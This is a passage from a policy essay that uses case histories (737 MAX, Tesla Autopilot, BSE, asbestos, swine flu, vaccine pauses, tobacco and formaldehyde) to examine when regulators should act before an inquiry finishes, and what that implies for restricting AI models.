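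The remedy also took far longer than expected. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after what it describes as a 20-month review. In December 2018 its officials had weighed seven months of risk. Without the second crash, they might have had to accept almost two years of it, with a growing fleet. The agency moved faster the next time. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), it grounded 171 aircraft on 6 January 2024, the day after a door plug failed in flight.

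### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and maintains speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Between January 2018 and July 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of 11 crashes in which Teslas using the system had struck vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. It opened an investigation on 13 August 2021. Tesla owners could use Autopilot as before during the investigation, so waiting was the default until the agency finished, and nobody had to argue for it.

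By June 2022, NHTSA had examined 16 such crashes in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the paper that moved the case to its second stage. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for eight seconds on average. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none braked or swerved between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about inattention until the last minute, and four of these gave none at all. The drivers were apparently meeting the monitoring system's requirements and still not paying enough attention. NHTSA also looked closely at 191 crashes of all types and removed those with outside causes or too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver responded too little or too late.

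The agency also stated in that paper that a driver's misuse of a system doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable. So it already had the evidence and the legal argument it later relied on, but it investigated for another 18 months. After discussions with the agency in late 2023, Tesla announced on 12 December that it would recall about two million cars. The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings.

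NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed the case the following April. By then the agency had reviewed 956 crashes, and it had set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the inquiry. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
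| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

At least 13 of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed were fatal, killing 14 people. The agency concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of confidence but did little to keep them attentive, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

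The additional 18 months improved the evidence. NHTSA had over four times as many usable crashes, had compared Autopilot with other makers' systems, and had found that slippery roads were a separate problem. Stronger evidence helps the agency because it can force a recall only after formally finding a defect, and the manufacturer may contest that finding. But a software update costs little and is easy to revise if it proves excessive. NHTSA could have asked Tesla for stronger warnings in the summer of 2022 and kept investigating. By the earlier calculation, even a modest chance of preventing deaths would have justified acting, because the unrecoverable cost was small.

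How many deaths earlier action could have prevented is much less clear than for the 737 MAX. NHTSA's closing summary does not date the fatal crashes, so we cannot tell how many happened after June 2022. The remedy may also have been too weak to prevent many of them. On the day NHTSA closed the case, it opened a new one to check whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and, Quartz reports, the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns.

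NHTSA also lacked some basic facts when its investigation ended. CarExpert's *Tesla accounts for most US driver-assist crashes, but there's a caveat* describes the agency's warning, published with an earlier set of figures, that manufacturers differ widely in how well they record crashes. A company whose cars send it detailed data will report more crashes than one that relies on complaints. A count of crashes also can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall, since that depends on how far people drive with it and how often they would have crashed without it. The agency didn't need to settle that question to show that the warnings were too weak, and it could already do so in 2022.

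The pace of investigations has not changed much since. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that a first-stage inquiry into a more advanced Tesla system ran for 17 months and covered nine crashes.

### BSE

British officials took precautions against BSE before anyone knew whether it could infect people. Their mistake was to tell the public and the people carrying out the precautions that there was nothing to worry about.

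Vets identified BSE in cattle in 1986. In 1988, the government asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on its implications. None of them had active research experience with this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. In early 1989 they reported that the risk to humans appeared remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years, ministers repeated that the risk was remote and mostly left out the warning. The group's best guess, based on very little evidence, became the official basis for assuring people that beef was safe.

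Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry, which took more than two years and cost £27 million. When his findings came out in October 2000, the agriculture minister quoted the summary in Parliament. According to the summary, the government had thought the danger to people was slight and had worried mainly about "an alarmist overreaction" (Hansard, 2000). Phillips concluded that officials had sincerely feared a false alarm, and he did not find that anyone had lied, but he considered their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

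The reassurance also weakened the interim precautions, because people enforce a rule less strictly when they have heard that the danger is negligible. From 1989, slaughterhouses had to keep the most dangerous cattle organs out of human food. That rule relied on thousands of workers and inspectors doing an unpleasant job carefully, but the government never told them that human lives might depend on it. Hansard also records this finding, along with a reference to "unacceptable delay" in putting policy into effect.

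Officials had chances to correct course. In 1990, a cat developed a disease of the same kind as BSE, a sign that BSE might cross between species. Phillips found that the chief veterinary officer should not have given his minister the impression that a connection with BSE was unlikely, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*. The article also reports that two other senior officials should have tried to involve the health department before March 1988. Ministers waited for proof, reacting "to scientific fact and not scientific suspicion", as The Scientist put it, and ignored warnings that nobody could yet substantiate.

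On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, who had developed a new and fatal brain disease called variant CJD. The EU banned British beef exports a week later. *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (Brown, 2000) quotes Phillips's conclusion that scientists had found the probable link "as early as was reasonably possible". So faster research would not have helped much. The government failed in what it did and what it told people while the research was going on.

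Variant CJD has killed about 180 people in Britain. Many of them may have eaten infected beef before the precautions began in 1989, so nobody can say how many deaths better enforcement would have prevented. The damage to trust is clearer. The public felt betrayed in 1996, and Phillips found that confidence in official statements about risk had also suffered. According to The Health Foundation's summary, he recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and be open about them.

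### Asbestos

Asbestos harmed people so slowly that no single event forced a decision. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned of its "evil effects". A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles, which Deane reported were injuring workers when they hung in the air of a room in any quantity. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the EU followed the next year. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, traces what happened in between.

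In 1906, the physician Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient who had worked with asbestos and claimed that nine fellow workers had died. Murray added that the disease was less likely to occur than before. Nobody checked the claim of nine deaths or examined the surviving workers at the factory, although Deane had already suggested what kinds of mortality statistics would help. The agency describes Murray's reasoning as an early example of the common fallacy of treating "no evidence of harm" as evidence of no harm. The timeline in *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight* lists a French report from the same year that recorded 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory.

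Asbestos differs from the other cases because nobody was investigating its dangers in 1906, so the committee had no findings to wait for. Waiting has option value only if planners learn something in the meantime. Counting the deaths at one factory would have taken little effort, and the result could have changed how a whole industry worked.

Britain first regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning. But use kept growing for decades, and imports to what is now the EU did not peak until the mid-1970s. If effective control means ending the use of asbestos, the delay was a century.

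Part of the reason is that mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, peaks in a country 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports do, so deaths from the imports of the 1970s would be peaking only about now. Health experts cited in the same timeline expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over 35 years from exposure that had already happened. By the time enough people had died to convince everyone, a ban could no longer prevent most of the deaths still to come.

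Lecture slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics, draw on the agency's work to recommend avoiding "paralysis by analysis" and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern". That standard would be too loose for a ban, since many substances meet it. But in 1906 it would have been enough to justify counting deaths and improving ventilation.

### Quick harms and slow ones

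| Case | From first warning to effective control | From exposure to visible harm | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 4½ months | Minutes | A second crash |
| Autopilot | Almost 6 years, if the recall works | Seconds, but the cause shows only across many crashes | A finished investigation |
| BSE | About 8 years | Around a decade or more | Human deaths |
| Asbestos | A century | Several decades | Accumulated deaths |

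In all four cases, an activity continued because the authorities trusted somebody to contain the danger. The FAA counted on pilots, the British government counted on slaughterhouse workers, the 1906 committee heard that factories were already dealing with the dust, and Autopilot depended on drivers. Some of these people did not know what the danger was. Only NHTSA properly checked whether the people it relied on could do what the policy required, and after finding that drivers were failing, it left the arrangement in place for another year and a half. Checking this was often much easier than answering the question under investigation. A few dozen pilots in a simulator could have tested the one-in-100 assumption within weeks, long before anyone finished explaining the Lion Air crash.

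The authorities also tended to wait for more certainty than they needed for the next step. The FAA did not need a final accident report to ground an aircraft, and the British government did not need proof of human infection to tell slaughterhouse workers why their job mattered.

How quickly harm appears makes the largest difference. When harm is quick and visible, authorities reverse a bad decision to wait, but only after people have died. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, and everyone could see how many people the delay had killed. When harm is slow, each year of waiting adds victims who will not fall ill until long afterwards, so the decision to wait looks right while it is doing the damage. A regulator who intends to wait for visible harm should therefore ask how long that harm would take to appear, because if it would take 50 years, a decade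 without visible harm is almost no evidence of safety.

Harm that happens quickly can also be hard to recognize, as it was with Autopilot. Every crash was obvious, but each looked like the fault of one careless driver, and NHTSA found the flaw in the warnings only when it put the reports together. It had those reports largely because it had ordered manufacturers in June 2021 to report such crashes. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 are more like this case than like asbestos, because a break-in happens at a particular time and has a victim who may notice it. Gradual effects of AI on skills or on how people form opinions would be closer to asbestos.

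These four cases are a biased sample because inquiries investigate disasters. An inquiry can cost £27 million, and nobody pays for one when a decision to wait turns out well. Officials who rightly dismissed a weak warning leave few records, so the cases can't show how often waiting is a mistake. The cases also make the right choice look more obvious than it was. In December 2018, the FAA's figures gave a better than 97% chance that nothing would happen before the fix arrived. A fair test would also count false alarms, which the European Environment Agency later tried to do.

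## What happened when authorities acted before the findings were in?

In 1976, the US government acted on the chance of a disaster without waiting for proof, as critics say the FAA should have done in 2018. It vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disease. Other early actions, including the vaccine pauses of 2021, two moratoria on biological research and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, had very different results.

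### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, identified an unfamiliar flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one recruit had died. The virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, but searches of the surrounding communities found no further cases, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), whose first author, David Sencer, headed the CDC at the time.

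The CDC's advisers nevertheless recommended vaccinating the whole population. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and popular theories held that flu pandemics came every 11 years and that virulent strains returned after 60 or 70. The advisers were also in a hurry because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, were about to slaughter the roosters and would then have been unable to resume production for several months. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

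Injections began on 1 October, although there was still no sign that the virus was spreading. In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and more reports soon followed from three states. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, describes how the CDC then surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs of an increased risk. The statistics did not convince every expert, but officials reasoned that a consent form had to state the risk, and they could not state it until they had measured it. They suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

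The side effect was real. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. An early estimate put the risk of death at one in 2 million, or about 20 deaths among those vaccinated. More than 25 years later, the US Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee still rated the evidence one grade below the highest, meaning that it favoured a causal link but did not establish one. If officials had insisted on certainty before suspending the vaccine, they would have waited for decades.

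Buying the vaccine was a reasonable bet. The much milder pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of an economic loss that size, spending $135 million made sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it into people. The roosters set a deadline only for making it. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, they suggest that the government could have made the vaccine, prepared the states and waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. One of the CDC's advisers had proposed a stockpile in March. Sencer thought that distribution would take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic, when doctors gave only about a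 quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. But sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months.

The case for a stockpile depends on how many more people would have died because of those two months of delay. At one death per 2 million people vaccinated, vaccinating 200 million would have killed about 100. If waiting for a trigger would have led to 10,000 more deaths in a pandemic, early vaccination was the better choice as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 1%, even if the side effect had been known in advance. The decision in March is therefore hard to call reckless. But by October, eight months without an outbreak should have lowered everyone's estimate of that probability, and nobody had said how far it would have to fall before the plan changed.

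*Reflections* counts three reviews "of a sort" during the programme, in June, July and December. But officials had never written down the plan's assumptions, including that one dose per person would be enough and that manufacturers would not need new liability legislation. Both proved wrong over the summer. Sencer and the assistant health secretary had also refused, with some pride, to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. As long as they told Ford only that a pandemic was possible, he had no grounds for changing course. The adviser who proposed the stockpile had asked, in effect, what evidence would make them do something else, and no one answered.

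Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but they maintain that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They add that such rare side effects appear only when many people are vaccinated. At one case per 100,000, a trial would need about 300,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case. No realistic delay for testing would have revealed the problem, so it was the kind of harm Gans models, one that society can discover only through use.

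### The vaccine pauses of 2021

European governments suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021, during a pandemic in which pausing vaccination could lead to deaths. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began investigating blood clots on 11 March, and 17 EU countries had stopped using the vaccine by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The EMA had counted 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, a rate no higher than in the general population, and the World Health Organization advised countries to keep using the vaccine. On 18 March the EMA declared that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries resumed within days, but Denmark and Norway never did.

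The reassuring comparison covered clots of all kinds, but some doctors were worried about a rare and dangerous combination of clots and low blood platelets. On 7 April the EMA listed this combination as a very rare side effect. By then the agency had reviewed 86 reports of clots in unusual places, 18 of them fatal, from a region where about 25 million people had received the vaccine. Twelve European countries restricted the vaccine to older people that month, because they faced more danger from Covid-19 and less from the clots. The governments that paused were therefore right to suspect a danger, although most people were still safer with the vaccine than without it, as the EMA had said.

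The US pause carried less risk than Europe's. On 13 April 2021, health agencies recommended suspending the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of the same condition among nearly 7 million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal. During the pause, they told doctors how to recognise the condition and not to treat it with heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it could make the condition worse. The vaccine accounted for less than 5% of US doses, and most people could get another brand. In much of Europe vaccines were scarce, so a week's delay probably did some harm.

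Critics of the pauses worried most about trust. A YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries that March found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) compared vaccination in 19 countries that paused with nine that did not, before and after the pause, controlling for supplies. The share of adults with at least one dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, and the share with two doses was about 1.5 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

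The study rules out a collapse in vaccination, but a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The reported p-value for first doses, 0.86, implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction. Jain and Lorgelly acknowledge that people in the nine other countries also watched the news, and those people may have lost confidence too. The comparison would miss any loss shared by both groups, because it measures only the difference between them. The study also left out Denmark and Norway.

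Evidence from single countries is also mixed. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research by Deiana and colleagues, who found that the suspension led Italians to switch to the Pfizer vaccine, especially in regions where people often searched online for side effects. In the United States, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* used two large online surveys and concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. That trend is hard to interpret because willing people left the group as they got vaccinated.

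Jain and Lorgelly advise regulators not to abandon their usual safety procedures just because a pause might damage confidence. That seems fair, since the clots were real and the predicted harm to trust was speculative and turned out to be small, or at least hard to find.

### Two moratoria on research

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might resist antibiotics or spread cancer, although nobody had seen this happen. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments suspected of being riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines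 based on this agreement in June 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as experience suggested that the hazards were small.

The fears proved mostly unfounded, but the pause delayed only a few kinds of experiment for several months, and it led to rules under which the field grew quickly. The organisers were experts in the work they were pausing, and they knew when they would meet to reconsider it. Even so, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter calling for the pause, soon regretted signing it.

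The US government ordered the second moratorium in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy. Its biosecurity advisers finished their review and delivered their recommendations in May 2016, but the NIH did not lift the pause until 19 months later, in December 2017, which was much later than officials had originally expected.

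People still disagree about whether the three-year pause was worthwhile. Supporters of the research say that it helps scientists spot dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines, and that the pause delayed this work. Opponents reply that a single escape could start a pandemic. The record can't settle the argument, because a pause that prevented an accident would look the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing. It does show that a temporary measure can stay in force after the review that justified it has ended.

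### Germany's nuclear closures

Germany's nuclear reactor closures also began as a temporary measure. In March 2011, days after an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Angela Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months while it reviewed the safety of all 17. Its reactor safety advisers reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. The government closed the seven permanently anyway, along with an eighth that was already out of service, and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. German courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the initial shutdown of the Biblis plant, partly because the state had not given the owner a proper hearing.

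Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of this comes from air pollution deaths, because power stations burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost electricity. An earlier version put the total considerably higher, at $12.2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

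Jarvis and colleagues conclude that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident could consider the closures worthwhile. By a rough calculation, if a serious accident would cost €200 billion, the closures would have to cut the annual chance of one by 1.5 to 4 percentage points to justify their cost. If it would cost €2 trillion, perhaps because a large city had to be evacuated permanently, they would have to cut that chance by 0.15 to 0.4 percentage points, which is less obviously implausible for 17 reactors.

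Supporters of the closures can raise other objections to the estimate. A 2002 law had already set Germany on course to close its reactors by about 2022, and the government had extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima. Compared with that older plan, the 2011 decision changed much less. If the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, some of the pollution should also be subtracted. The deaths are estimated from pollution's effects on whole populations, and the cost depends on the value economists assign to a life. These objections could greatly reduce the estimated cost, but they don't show that the benefits exceeded it. It is hard to see how they could have in the early years, when coal replaced much of the lost power.

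### Are false alarms rare?

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, which traced the long delay over asbestos, contained only cases in which authorities acted too late. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume, published in 2013, included Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which looked for such examples. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They gathered 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles.

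Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national ones, and otherwise on published studies. They sorted the cases as follows.

| Category | Example | Why it was or wasn't a false alarm |
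|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third) | Acid rain | It damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States |
| The jury is still out (about a third) | Mobile phones and brain tumours | Studies could not rule out harm from long-term use |
| Unregulated alarm | The MMR vaccine and autism | The fear was unfounded, but no regulator restricted the vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The halt in building US nuclear plants | Critics looked at accidents and ignored waste and cost |
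| Trade-off between risks | Nitrites in cured meat | Nitrites can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
| False alarm (four cases) | Swine flu | The epidemic never came |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 decision to require warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms "is misplaced" and that such alarms are few compared with missed dangers.

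The four cases are convincing, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Four out of 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that met a strict definition, and nobody counted all the precautions, so we can't tell from it what share of precautions turned out to be unnecessary. Even within the 88 cases, the result depends heavily on how one treats the undecided ones. Counting only the real risks and the accepted false alarms gives about four out of 33, or 12%. If all the undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the share would be about 33 out of 62, or 53%.

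Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a further objection when Hansen and colleagues first published the count. He argued that they labelled many uncertain risks as real without proof of harm, for instance by treating a regulator's cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as a cause. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms. The 2013 chapter kept the total of four.

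The definition also depends on whether the danger was real, but a policymaker needs to know whether the response was worth its cost. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it harmed some high-altitude forests, although a US government assessment found no known damage to most others. Nuclear accidents are possible, so Germany's reactor closures would presumably not count as a false alarm either. Yet if Jarvis and colleagues are even roughly right, those closures cost far more than the swine flu programme. The vaccine pauses would not count because the clots were real, and the definition has no category for critics' complaint that the pauses were excessive.

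Collections of false alarms are biased samples, just as collections of disasters are. Critics of regulation choose cases where they dislike the rules, and many of those cases are controversial because the science is unsettled. The harm from a false alarm is also often harder to see than the harm from a disaster. For example, nobody can identify the people who fell ill from food that irradiation would have made safe.

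Acting early can also prevent people from learning whether it was necessary. If a ban prevents harm, the absence of victims looks like proof that the product was safe. If the ban was unnecessary, people may never use the product enough to find out. Short pauses, such as the vaccine pauses of 2021, are easier to judge because millions of people then resumed using the vaccines and doctors knew what to look for.

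### Why history gives no base rate for AI

Someone deciding whether to restrict an AI model could use the base rate, the share of warnings of this kind that prove correct, as a starting value for p in the earlier calculations. To estimate it, a researcher would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes and a consistent test of which ones came true. Neither of the European collections was built this way.

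Even a perfect list of cases from food, medicines and aircraft might be a poor guide to AI. Experts had the record of past flu pandemics to draw on in 1976, and they still misjudged the new strain. Frontier models have a much shorter history, and each generation can do things the last could not, so a warning that was premature for one model may be correct for its successor.

Precautions also make the AI record hard to interpret. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 may never learn whether these mattered. If no attack occurs, the safeguards may have worked or the models may have been harmless anyway. The record will also be skewed toward warnings that came true. Future collections of such warnings will include the break-ins of summer 2026, while few people will write about a model that worried its testers and then caused no harm.

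Case histories are better evidence of how early action goes wrong than of how often it does. The swine flu programme tied an urgent decision to one that could wait, and the gain-of-function pause continued after the advice had arrived. Officials can look for those faults in a proposed AI restriction without knowing any base rate. To estimate the probability that the danger is real, they need evidence about the particular system, and a developer often controls that evidence and how quickly the regulator gets it.

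## Can a pending inquiry be used to stall?

A company that profits from a product while it is under review has a reason to prolong the review. In Scientific American's *How Senator Vitter Battled the EPA Over Formaldehyde's Link to Cancer*, James Huff, who studied chemical causes of cancer for the US government, said of formaldehyde, "Delay means money." The US government took 27 years to update its assessment of the chemical, which is found in plywood and glue, and several of the delays began with a reasonable-sounding request to wait for better evidence. Cigarette makers had been making the same request since the 1950s.

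### Cigarettes and the call for more research

In 1954, after prominent studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They could keep a controversy going by funding research and publicizing the views of scientists who doubted the link.

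A company can use this method without faking a result, because scientists can always study a question further and a company that pays for more studies can truthfully say that research is continuing. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, called this a "holding strategy" in a 1972 internal memo, which SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations, reproduces from a US government lawsuit. He wrote that for nearly 20 years the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", while encouraging research as the only way to settle the matter. An employee of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had put it more bluntly in 1969, writing "Doubt is our product" in a memo quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

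Scientists had considered the evidence sufficient long before either memo. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1957 study group, with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute, that found the link proven beyond a reasonable doubt. Two years later, a group of leading statisticians and epidemiologists answered the critics in detail. They conceded that there was more to learn, but said that a doctrine of not assessing existing knowledge until all the evidence was in "would be a novel one for science". The findings the companies kept offering had no information value, because they could no longer change what a sensible government would do.

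Companies can also raise the standard of proof as the evidence comes in. When studies showed that second-hand smoke was harmful, the tobacco industry campaigned for officials to disregard any study that found a relative risk below two, meaning that exposure less than doubled the chance of disease. *The Science for Profit Model* puts the relative risks from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so no accurate study could have passed. Yet a relative risk of 1.3 can mean a great deal of harm when a disease is common. If 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people developed heart disease, there would be 30 extra cases in every 10,000 exposed people.

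A high standard is sometimes justified, because weak statistical associations often turn out to be spurious. This standard was suspicious because the people who proposed it had a stake in the result, and because it excluded effects of exactly the size researchers were finding.

Narrowing an inquiry's scope and withholding data are related methods. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to examine how industry lawyers helped select research projects. Lawyers preparing for lawsuits have a reason to avoid studies that might hurt their client's case. Much later, when the British government consulted on plain cigarette packs, two tobacco companies submitted a very large volume of evidence. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* found that the companies held published studies to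 perfectionist standards and tried to shift attention from packaging to less relevant research. They also left out the industry's own highly relevant research on packaging.

### Twenty-seven years of formaldehyde

The IRIS programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates how toxic chemicals are. Officials use these estimates to set pollution limits, though the estimates are not rules themselves. IRIS classed formaldehyde as a probable human carcinogen in 1989, and the EPA began updating its assessment in 1997. In 2003 and 2004, two federal institutes published follow-up studies of about 26,000 and 11,000 industrial workers, which suggested that formaldehyde might also cause leukaemia.

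In November 2004, the chairman of the Senate's environment committee, James Inhofe, asked the EPA to wait until the National Cancer Institute had updated the larger study. He indicated that the update would take at most 18 months. The EPA agreed, but the update was still unfinished more than three years later, according to *Chemical Assessments* (Stephenson, 2008), testimony to Congress from its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The institute published the update in May 2009, and it reinforced the earlier findings. Workers with higher exposure had a 78% greater risk of leukaemia than those with lower exposure.

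The EPA's choice of which estimate to use in the meantime made the long wait worse. While the assessment was unfinished, the agency's air office considered the old IRIS estimate outdated and used one from an industry-funded institute, which put formaldehyde's potency about 2,400 times lower. On that basis, it exempted some wood-products factories from an emissions standard in 2004. A federal court struck the rule down in 2007, holding that the agency had no authority to make the exemption. The EPA also used the low estimate in a national survey, which found that formaldehyde added little to the cancer risk in New Jersey. When state officials redid the analysis with the IRIS estimate, formaldehyde was the second-largest contributor to that risk, after diesel soot. Yet an EPA official told the GAO that an estimate based on the new worker studies would probably be close to the old IRIS one.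 The agency could have kept using the IRIS estimate until it had a better one.

On the day the updated study appeared in 2009, the Formaldehyde Council, a trade group, disputed it and called for a full review by the National Academy of Sciences, which would give the EPA another report to wait for. Senator David Vitter then blocked the appointment of a senior EPA official until the agency agreed to such a review. The EPA had planned to use its own panel of outside advisers, which could have finished in 12 to 16 months for about $200,000. An Academy review usually took 18 to 24 months and cost at least four times as much. Scientific American reports that Vitter had received nearly $41,000 that year from companies, trade groups and lobbyists with an interest in formaldehyde. His spokesman said Vitter wanted the review because many hurricane survivors had fallen ill in government trailers contaminated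 with the chemical, and the public needed reliable information. Three Democratic lawmakers also wanted the review.

The National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023) reports that an earlier committee found in 2011 that the EPA's earlier draft was unclear and inconsistent, with poorly documented methods. So a request for review can serve an industry's interests and still lead to better science. A regulator who rejected every request from an interested party would have missed those faults, although the agency's own advisers might have found them sooner.

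The delay that followed is harder to defend. EPA staff completed a revised draft in 2017, and in January 2018 the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, told the Senate that he understood the study was finished, according to PEER, a campaign group that later sued for its release. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2019) found that between June and December 2018 the agency's leaders had told the programme to stop its assessment process while they discussed priorities. The EPA did not release an updated draft until April 2022, or a final version until August 2024. The final version concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes myeloid leukaemia and two cancers of the nose and throat, according to AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024).

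The argument has since moved to another EPA office, which decides whether chemicals need restrictions. In December 2025, that office reopened its own calculations and proposed basing them on irritation of the eyes and airways. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* explains that outside reviewers recommended this and that limits based on irritation would also protect people against cancer. California's health-hazard agency, OEHHA (2026), objected that the revision was not based on new science. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, welcomed the change and called the IRIS work flawed. This may not be another stall, because the EPA still considers the risk unreasonable and says it is continuing to draft restrictions to avoid delaying protection (EPA, 2025).

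Formaldehyde was one of many delayed assessments. By the end of 2007, 48 of the programme's 70 unfinished assessments were more than five years old. Stephenson says that if an assessment takes more than about two years, scientists publish new studies in the meantime, and staff may have to redo key analyses and send them back for review, which delays it further. The assessment of naphthalene, a component of jet fuel, was back at the drafting stage after six years. The Defense Department, which might have had to pay for cleaning up its bases, had pressed for more research and could comment on drafts without the public seeing its comments. The White House budget office ordered the programme to drop five assessments of short-term exposure, without giving the EPA a reason.

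### How a demand for evidence can distort AI policy

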